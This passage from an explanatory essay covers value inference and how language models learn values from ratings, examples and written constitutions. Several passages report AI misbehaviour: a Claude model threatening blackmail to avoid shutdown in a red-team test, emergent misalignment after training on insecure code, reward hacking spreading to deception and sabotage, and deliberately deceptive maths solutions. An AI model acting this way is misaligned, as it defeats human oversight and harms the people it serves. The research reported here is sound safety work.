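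For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof is trivial, because we can choose a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π. Watching Joan in more environments cannot help, since π already covers every situation. Three strange pairs always fit her:

- Joan wants nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour anyway.
- Joan gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she does and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
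- Joan gets −1 for doing exactly what she does and 0 for anything else, and she always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

If a reward function and a way of pursuing it fit someone's behaviour, the opposite reward function pursued in the opposite way fits too. If Joan wants her patients to live and acts sensibly on that aim, she behaves exactly like someone who wants them to die and reliably chooses whatever serves that aim worst.

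Preferring simpler pairs doesn't exclude the strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to generate Joan's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than a program for the behaviour alone. The strange pairs need programs only slightly longer than that, so they are among the simplest that fit. Reversing a pair adds only two minus signs, which barely changes the length.

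The pair we would consider reasonable is probably longer, because it has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, seemingly more for chocolate than for wine. A good account of those people would have to include such details.

This last step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with informal arguments. They grant that someone could rig a programming language to make the reasonable pair short, just as we could rig the vocabulary of the nurses' code with "mixed". But the result about opposites doesn't depend on the conjecture. In any ordinary programming language, simplicity gives us almost no reason to think that Joan wants her patients to live rather than die.

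### Assumptions that exclude perverse values

People infer each other's wishes all the time, and they often agree about what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about values and rationality that they did not learn from observation alone. The simplest is that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want, which rules out the interpretation that Joan wants to kill her patients but keeps failing.

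That assumption can mislead us when someone makes the same mistake repeatedly. If Joan keeps putting off a phone call to a patient's daughter, a system that expects only random errors will infer that she doesn't want to make it. Skalse and Abate describe attempts to model more of people's psychology, such as their attitudes to risk or their tendency to give too much weight to the immediate future. They report a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of behaviour led to large errors in the inferred rewards, and a better model led to smaller ones. Other researchers have tried to learn the model of behaviour from data, but have run into practical difficulties. Skalse and Abate doubt that any model will be completely accurate, so it matters how much error the inference can tolerate.

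Another approach is to look at how a person reaches a decision. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want to win money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think from his confident manner that his hand is better. These aims are opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call. If we could see that she was estimating her chances from the cards, we would conclude that she wanted the money. But we would still have to know which process in her brain was an estimate of the cards.

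Joan could also tell us that she wants her patients to live. But speaking is an action, so a planner that makes her act against her values could also make her misreport them. Her statement is evidence of her values only if we assume that people usually try to describe their values truthfully. This assumption is easy to accept, and anyone who uses reflective equilibrium to infer values already relies on it.

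Order effects, like those in the trolley cases, make Armstrong and Mindermann wary of people's accounts of their own values. They mention reflective equilibrium only briefly, as one of several proposals that are "underdefined and disputed". The formal model by Beisbart and colleagues defines it more fully, although someone still has to choose the model's weights and sentences. Once we trust Joan's statements, the remaining doubts are much smaller. We know that she isn't trying to kill anyone, though we may not know whether she cares more about youth or about years gained.

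### Choosing for the worst case

If several reward functions still fit, most algorithms pick one and treat it as correct. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. If F is the feasible set and L(R, x) is what we would lose by choosing x when R is the true reward function, we choose the x that minimises:

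max L(R, x) over all R in F

In the earlier case of the patient with a 30% chance, Joan may value either a good outcome or giving him a chance. A transplant is worth 3 if she values outcomes and 5 if she values giving him a chance, and dialysis is worth 4 either way, so either option could be worse than the other by 1. A third option, waiting a month for a better match, is worth 3.4 or 4.4 respectively. Waiting is at most 0.6 worse than the best alternative, so it is the robust choice.

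But Joan would not choose to wait under either reward function. The robust method also doesn't account for how likely each function is. If we were 90% sure that she values outcomes, dialysis would lose only 0.1 on average, compared with 0.6 for waiting. Lazzati and Metelli use the worst case because they assume we have no such probabilities. When the aim is to recover the reward function itself, their method can return one that doesn't fit the data, because it chooses a function in the middle of those that do.

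They illustrate the approach with a simulated driver, also called Alice, who likes some objects on a road more than others. The task is to estimate how much more she would like always steering right than always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the feasible set still allowed any difference from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm returned the midpoint, 0.2, which could be wrong by at most 0.82. A method that picked an arbitrary reward function from the set could have been wrong by up to 1.64.

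The limit on the error is useful, but the range includes both negative and positive numbers, so we can't tell which way Alice would rather steer. In Greco and colleagues' terms, each direction is possibly preferred and neither is necessarily preferred. Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more feedback in such cases, or accepting a weaker guarantee.

Robust choice also depends on excluding perverse reward functions beforehand. Suppose Joan's only options are a transplant and dialysis, and we add the function that values a bad outcome. Dialysis could now lose 3 and the transplant still only 1, so we would choose the transplant because of a motive that nobody believes she has. If the feasible set contained the opposite of every function in it, as Armstrong and Mindermann's result allows, any two options would tie when compared with each other, because whatever one could lose under some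 function, the other could lose under its opposite. Lazzati and Metelli avoid this by assuming that demonstrations come within a known distance of the best behaviour and that comparisons are correct. Joan's choices alone could not justify these assumptions.

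## How language models extend values from examples and written principles

Developers of language models rarely write a reward function by hand. They specify what they want through sample dialogues, ratings that compare two answers and, in some cases, a written set of principles called a constitution. However much of this material they supply, users will ask about cases it doesn't cover, and training has to determine how the model responds to them.

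Suppose the hospital adapts a language model to answer questions about its kidney waiting list. The model has already gone through pretraining, in which it learned to predict an enormous quantity of text, so it can imitate many moral outlooks. Joan writes some sample answers, and the developers train the model to produce similar ones. She then compares pairs of answers, and the developers use her choices to train a reward model, a second system that gives each answer a number r. They usually assume that:

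P(Joan prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

This is the earlier formula for noisy choices with β = 1, so a response whose reward is higher by 1 again has a 73% chance of being preferred. Finally, the developers train the language model to earn high rewards without moving too far from its previous behaviour. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl et al., 2025) points out that the reward model can score any answer, although it has learned from comparatively little human feedback. If Joan has never rated an answer about patients who refuse dialysis, the verdict comes partly from the reward model's extrapolation and partly from tendencies the language model picked up in pretraining.

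Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic, replaces many of the human ratings with written principles. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a principle and revises it, and the developers train it on the revisions. A model then compares pairs of answers using the same principles, and its choices replace those of human raters. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original method draws one principle at random for each critique or comparison, so no training step requires an answer to satisfy the whole list.

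### Training as wide reflective equilibrium

These rounds of drafting, criticism and revision look rather like a person adjusting judgements and principles to each other. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, works out the comparison component by component:

| Wide reflective equilibrium | Training a language model |
|---|---|
| unfiltered moral reactions | the raw text used in pretraining |
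| considered judgements | sample dialogues and ratings that people have selected |
| principles | the constitution, the aims built into the reward model, and the regularities in the trained model's behaviour |
| background theories | ethics, law and social science, but also the constitution and other standing instructions |
| mutual adjustment | repeated rounds of answering, criticism and retraining |
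| equilibrium | a stable set of aims that the developers can defend |

Brophy also treats red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, as the counterpart of looking for counterexamples. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 gave ordinary answers that fitted the principles, but in one such test in 2025 it violated them by threatening to reveal a fictional engineer's affair to avoid being shut down.

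The constitution appears in two rows of the table. This is a problem for the comparison because Daniels required background theories to provide independent support, and a constitution cannot provide that for itself.

Brophy accepts that the comparison fails in other ways. In Brophy's view, a language model has no moral beliefs to bring into balance, so the designers do any real reflection. The designers also aim mainly at safe behaviour, whereas philosophers use the method to find out which beliefs are justified. And when an answer conflicts with a principle in Constitutional AI, the training changes the answer, not the principle. Joan could instead keep her verdict about the 20-year-old and give up "most years gained".

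Developers rewrite their written principles between models. Brophy proposes making this part of the method by having people review the constitution when a model's answers and the principles keep conflicting. Brophy also suggests having several models argue from different moral theories. Brophy calls these proposals preliminary and has not tested them.

The larger difficulty in saying whose values the model ends up with is that no single person holds all the components. Strangers wrote the pretraining text, Joan rated the answers and the developers wrote the principles. When her ratings conflict with their principles, neither she nor the developers are told, and training produces whatever compromise earns the most reward. We could call the result stable, but we couldn't attribute it to Joan or the developers as a view they had reached by reflection.

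In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic explains its reasons for most of what it asks, and hopes that Claude will reach a reflective equilibrium in which it endorses the document's core values after careful thought. Anthropic also invites its models to disagree and accepts that their disagreement could change its decisions, which would supply some of the missing revision. But a model trained on a document will probably endorse it whatever it contains, so the model's endorsement is even weaker evidence than the endorsement of the people in the park who defended answers they had never given.

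### Recovering principles from ratings

If ratings express principles, we might be able to work backwards from one to the other. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, set out to find the list of at most n principles that best enables a language model to reproduce a set of ratings. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Show a language model one rated pair of answers at a time and ask it for principles that would explain the choice.
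2. Group similar principles together.
3. Keep one principle from each group, at random.
4. Have a model apply each remaining principle to every pair, recording whether it favours the first answer, favours the second or doesn't apply.
5. Discard principles that are usually wrong or apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, and keep the n with the largest surplus of correct over incorrect votes.

*Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) observes that the whole method depends on the first step, because the model has to guess a general principle from a single pair. Joan's choice of the 30-year-old over the 70-year-old could suggest either "most years gained" or "youngest first". Testing these candidates on other pairs can eliminate bad guesses but can't supply a principle that no pair suggested.

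Findeis and colleagues first tried invented ratings that followed known rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The principles recovered from 30 pairs of answers per set often came close to those rules. They then took a public collection of 648 pairs, each rated by four people, fitted principles to 65 pairs and tested them on 65 others. The principles did no better than asking the model GPT-4o which answer was better. We can't tell from this result whether the principles explain the ratings, because the model already shared most of the raters' preferences.

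Reversing all the ratings made a better test. GPT-4o agreed with only 27% of the reversed ratings by default, but with 66% when given the recovered principles. On the whole collection, the figures were 34% and 61%. So the principles did carry information from the ratings to the model. A weaker model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, did no better than chance with the same principles.

Findeis and colleagues describe a recovered constitution as a lossy and non-unique summary of the ratings. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a constitution leaves open. They selected up to 30 principles for each combination of three collections of ratings and six language models. A language model using these principles reproduced an average of 64.5% of ratings it had not seen, compared with 50% for guessing.

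Different principles can reproduce the same ratings about equally well. On one collection of conversations, principles produced by a DeepSeek model reproduced 65.7% of the ratings, and principles produced by GPT-4o mini reproduced 66.0%. The DeepSeek model's principles favour answers that show understanding of the user's concern and attend to personal relationships. GPT-4o mini's principles favour answers that invite the user to say more and answers that give practical advice about cash flow. The cash flow principle seems to come from a single conversation about money.

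The two lists can have equal scores and still give different verdicts. Since each is wrong about a third of the time, they could in theory contradict each other on as many as 68% of the pairs. They might conflict on most cases, like "youngest first" and "most years gained", or they might nearly always agree for different reasons. We can't tell which from the scores alone. We also can't tell how many of the errors could be corrected, since the ratings came from many people who may have disagreed.

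### A list of principles is not yet a rule

Suppose Joan's recovered constitution contains three principles for choosing who gets a kidney: prefer the patient who would gain more years of life, prefer the younger patient, and prefer the one who has waited longer. Of two patients, the first would gain more years, and the second is younger and has waited longer. Under the same constitution, the second patient gets the kidney if each principle has one vote, but the first gets it if the principle about years takes priority because it has matched Joan's past choices most often.

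Clifford and colleagues compared several ways of combining principles. A majority vote reproduced 60.7% of the ratings, compared with 64.5% for a language model that was given the same list and chose an answer directly. The two methods agreed on only 73% of pairs. The language model apparently applied its own weighting of the principles, so some of its success came from that weighting rather than from the principles themselves.

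Choosing the simplest way of combining principles doesn't show which way the raters used, because simplicity depends on the notation, as it did with "mixed" and "promise-breaking". "Follow the majority" is short in English, but an exact majority vote over 29 principles needs at least 2¹⁴ = 16,384 end points when written as a decision tree that checks one principle at a time. A fixed order of priority needs only 59. A program that looks for small trees will therefore tend to produce a priority order, even if the raters were counting the principles on each side.

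Models can also interpret the wording of a single principle differently. When two models both judged that a principle applied to a pair of answers, they agreed on which answer it favoured 72% of the time. One model asked twice made the same choice 81% of the time, so inconsistency within a model explains only part of the disagreement between models. These models were weaker than the best current ones, which may apply principles more uniformly.

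Clifford and colleagues also tried improving the principles by discarding poor ones early and rewriting mediocre ones using cases they got wrong. Many of the rewritten principles contain exceptions, such as preferring complete information unless the detail obscures what matters. With the improved principles, majority voting rose to 64.6%, almost level with the language model's 65.5%, and the two now agreed on 78% of pairs, so the choice of voting rule mattered less. But different models still agreed about what a principle favoured only 73% of the time, which had hardly changed.

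### When the principles conflict or run out

Developers who write a constitution themselves start from principles instead of judgements, but they face the same problem. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) draws on hermeneutics, the study of interpretation, to argue that a clear principle can leave open how it applies. Someone still has to decide which features of a case are relevant, how broadly to read the principle and how much weight to give it against others. Adding more principles doesn't remove this step, because the new ones need interpreting too.

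Joan's "fair go" could mean either an equal chance of a kidney or a chance at a life of normal length. How an assistant interprets one answer can also affect later answers. If it has told a patient that "fair" means an equal chance, it can't easily switch to the other meaning two questions later.

Razeghi relies on measurements by Buyl and colleagues, who had GPT-4o apply 21 principles to pairs of answers from two public collections of safety ratings. Anthropic had gathered the principles from members of the public. Buyl and colleagues sort the pairs into three groups. In a consensus, at least one principle favours an answer and none opposes it. In a conflict, two principles favour different answers. In the remaining pairs, no principle favours either answer.

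Principles conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. In the rest, there was either a consensus or no guidance. When there was a consensus, the human raters went against it 29% of the time in one collection and 14% in the other. Buyl and colleagues call such ratings arbitrary. That seems too harsh, because a rater may have cared about something that none of the 21 principles mentions, and neither collection was built around those principles. GPT-4o may also have misapplied some of them. Joan would want to know which of these had happened before she changed a judgement or a principle, but the training uses the rating either way.

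Where principles conflicted, the researchers calculated how strongly each rater or model favoured each one, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses. In the harmlessness collection, the human raters gave most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty, and least to being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech, though no principle prevailed every time.

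Reward models trained on these ratings learned priorities similar to those of the human raters, ordering 14% and 21% of the pairs of principles differently. But two language models trained with those reward models ordered 71% and 44% of the pairs differently from the raters, about the same as before the training. The 71% figure may be weak evidence about the first model's values, because that model went against the consensus in two thirds of the cases where there was one. That is worse than chance, so the model may have been bad at comparing two answers in a prompt.

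A test that has a model choose between two ready-made answers also misses much of what a deployed model does. An assistant that receives an unclear question can ask what the user means, give a cautious answer or refuse. Razeghi points out that such a test can't measure how often it does each.

### Searching for cases on which models disagree

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for cases that written principles leave open. They started from a list of 3,307 values found in Claude models' conversations, drew 150,000 pairs at random and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph, without caveats, promising a company's board that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's costs.

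Twelve models from four companies answered the requests. Another model scored every answer on each of two values, from 0 (strongly opposes it) to 6 (strongly favours it). The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the scores for each value, took the larger of the two figures as the measure of disagreement, and counted 1.5 or more as high. Two models whose answers scored 6 and 3 would just reach this level. Among more than 300,000 requests, over 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least two models, and over 70,000 produced disagreement among most of the models.

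Models from different companies learn from different documents, so they can disagree even if each document is clear. Better evidence comes from five OpenAI models trained to follow the same published specification, which combines general principles with detailed rules. Zhang and colleagues gave the specification to three language models and had them judge whether each of the five models' answers complied. An answer passed if most of the judges found it compliant. The table gives the results for 1,000 requests of each kind.

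| Requests | All five models pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| chosen at random | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| high disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| high disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The researchers were most interested in the last column, because if five quite different answers all fail, the specification may contain incompatible requirements. They found such contradictions when they read these cases, although a flaw common to all five models' training could also make every answer fail.

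The first column bears more directly on underdetermination. In 17.9% of the requests that most divided OpenAI's models, all five answers followed the specification as far as the judges could tell, even though the models behaved very differently. Similarly, two different systems fitted everything Joan had said about nurses.

The judges agreed only about 70% of the time, often because they interpreted a principle differently. Among the requests with the greatest disagreement, all five models failed on 9.7% by majority vote, but on 49.4% if one judge's verdict was enough to count as a failure. Since the researchers designed every request to create a conflict, these figures don't measure how often ordinary users encounter one.

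Where the documents gave no clear answer, the models still had consistent leanings. Ethical responsibility tended to come first for Claude models, emotional depth for Google's Gemini, and efficiency for the OpenAI models and xAI's Grok. These leanings came from something other than the written principles, but the study could not separate the effects of pretraining, ratings and the developers' other choices.

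### Learning to apply unfamiliar principles

Developers can train a model to apply whatever principles they later supply, instead of teaching it one set. Bell and colleagues did this with five medium-sized models. For each training question, they drew 8 to 15 principles at random from a pool of 125. The model wrote a draft, checked it against the principles and revised it if necessary. It earned more reward if another model preferred the revision to the draft, and lost reward if its first drafts got worse.

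The researchers then tested the models on 16 principles left out of the training. They used a language model as the judge, after checking its ratings against people's. In 82.5–94.7% of comparisons, it rated the trained models' answers above those of models that had only received the principles as instructions. It rated them above the answers of models instructed to criticise and revise their drafts, without the special training, in 66.8–86.9% of comparisons. The advantage carried over to medical and financial principles, which the training hadn't included.

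So a model can learn a general skill of following principles without examples of each one. The hospital could write "give everyone a fair go" into its instructions and expect the assistant to take it seriously. But the judge prefers an answer only because it follows the principles better as the judge reads them. If the judge and the assistant both take "a fair go" to mean a lottery, the assistant will score well even if Joan meant a life of normal length. The training also revises the answer but not the principle, so it doesn't supply what Brophy found missing.

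### Narrow examples with broad effects

Training examples can affect a model's answers to questions that the people who wrote the examples never considered. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes computer code with security flaws and doesn't tell the user. On a selected set of open questions unrelated to programming, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave no harmful or hostile answers.

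The training examples fit at least two descriptions of the assistant's values. It may write insecure code but otherwise behave well, or it may be willing to harm people in general. Either kind of assistant would write the same code. The original developers' training favoured the first description, since the model had behaved well before it saw these examples, but the examples moved it some way towards the second. Most of its answers remained harmless, so it didn't adopt the second completely.

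In another version of the experiment, the assistant wrote the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a computer security class. The researchers found no such harmful answers after this training. The request changed what the code implied about the assistant. Similarly, passing over a 70-year-old suggests different things about Joan depending on whether she has just said that he would gain only six years or that old people are a burden.

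*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), a study at Anthropic, found a similar effect in reinforcement learning. A model that learned to cheat the tests in programming tasks became more likely to deceive and sabotage elsewhere. When the researchers added a line to the instructions saying that the cheating was acceptable, the model still cheated almost every time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%.

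Both experiments suggest that a reason attached to an example can determine which of several compatible value systems a model learns from it. They are weaker evidence about teaching good values, because each explanation worked by making bad conduct innocent. Attaching noble reasons to good conduct might not produce a model that holds those reasons. A developer would have to test that on cases where the stated reason and other plausible reasons lead to different conduct, as we did with Joan and the surgeon.

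### Letting a model make its own answers coherent

Reflective equilibrium asks a person to make their views fit together, and a language model can do something similar without any new ratings. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, cite both the formal model by Beisbart and colleagues and Dellsén's probabilistic one as forerunners. They start with a list of questions and define the coherence of a complete set of answers a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on as:

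χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

Each term of χ measures how well a starting model, called the prior, predicts an answer from the earlier ones. If the probabilities are consistent, the order of the questions makes no difference and χ is the logarithm of the probability of the whole set of answers.

The most coherent set need not contain the most likely answer to each question. In the paper's example, a person chooses sauces for burgers and chips. They use mayonnaise for both with probability 0.3, and each of four combinations without mayonnaise has probability 0.175. If we consider only burgers, mustard is more likely than mayonnaise, at 0.35 against 0.30. But mayonnaise for both has a coherence of −1.74, compared with −2.51 for each of the other four combinations. Dellsén's rule can likewise lead Joan to accept a verdict she thinks is probably wrong.

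Comparing every set of answers is impossible when there are many questions, so Qiu and colleagues change one answer at a time. They pick a question at random, have the model answer it again given its other current answers, and repeat. They prove that, under mild conditions, this process is eventually more likely to produce a set of answers the more coherent that set is. A debate between two copies of a model, in which each rewrites its argument in reply to the other, is the same process with two questions.

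Their main theorem concerns accuracy. Suppose we know the correct answers to N questions drawn at random. With probability 1 − δ, the share of all questions that a set gets right differs from its share of the N by at most:

√((−2χ + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N)

With 1,000 known answers and δ = 0.05, the limit is 23 percentage points for a set with a coherence of −50 and 71 points for one with −500. More coherent sets are therefore safer to extend to new questions. If we choose the set that does best on the known answers after subtracting this limit as a penalty, the theorem guarantees the most accuracy when the prior is as close as possible to the process that generates the correct answers. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model is the best prior available.

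They are careful not to overstate what they have proved. The theorem is about maximising a lower limit on accuracy for very unlucky samples, so another method could do better in ordinary cases. They haven't compared their method with the obvious alternatives, and they offer only a conjecture about why a model can often improve by seeking coherence alone, without checking any known answers.

In one test, a model with a billion parameters answered 100 school mathematics problems and then revised its answers over 40 rounds. Across 100 runs, average accuracy rose from 25% to 36%. The average for each run's best round was 46%, but this overstates the method's benefit because the best rounds were picked afterwards. Accuracy had fallen again by the end. The researchers suspect that too much pressure for coherence can trap a model in wrong answers that support each other. On 200 problems outside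 the process, accuracy rose from about 30% to about 40%.

In another test, GPT-5 wrote both honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and wrong solutions meant to convince. A far smaller model assigned higher probability to the deceptive solutions when it scored each one separately. But when it scored solutions to about five related problems together, the honest solutions helped predict each other more than the deceptive ones did. A false argument that looks fine by itself may be hard to reconcile with true statements about related problems.

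Neither test involved values. Mathematics has correct answers, and a set of true answers has to be consistent. Joan's case C had two consistent end states with the same score, so which one is more coherent depends on the prior. A model trained mostly on economists' writing might predict "most years gained" more easily, while one trained mostly on paediatricians' writing might predict "youngest first" more easily. A pretrained model is good at predicting what people tend to write, but that may differ from what Joan thinks.

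Qiu and colleagues suggest using a model that already has good values as the prior, because it would assign low probability to deceptive or harmful answers. This would extend the model's values to new questions but wouldn't correct them. By the same reasoning, if the prior were Betley and colleagues' model trained on insecure code, some hostile answers would become more coherent than before. Qiu and colleagues warn that a small flaw in the prior can have an arbitrarily large effect on a model's alignment, and they leave open whether coherence and the prior together determine a single equilibrium. Brandt's complaint about reshuffling prejudices has some force here, because the process adds no new judgements.

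### Having the model ask

A model can also fill a gap by asking the person. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people about what they wanted, using open questions or borderline cases it invented for them to judge. One topic was when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread. The researchers then tested how well the model could use the transcript to predict each person's verdicts on new cases.

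The interviews often led to better predictions than instructions participants had written or examples they had labelled. Participants also said that the interviews took less effort and raised considerations they hadn't thought of. Raising new considerations is useful if we want Joan to reflect, but it makes the result harder to interpret. If she had never considered whether a patient's dependants should count, and the model's question leads her to decide that they should, the interview has changed the values it was supposed to discover.

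A language model can choose questions without a list of the possible value systems, which methods that split a feasible set require. It can ask about lotteries even if no one has put a sentence about lotteries into the pool. But it may not ask the question that would divide the remaining systems, and it may stop once the transcript appears clear, even if several systems still fit it. The hospital could guard against this by having two differently trained models predict Joan's verdicts from the same interview, then asking her about the cases where their predictions differ.
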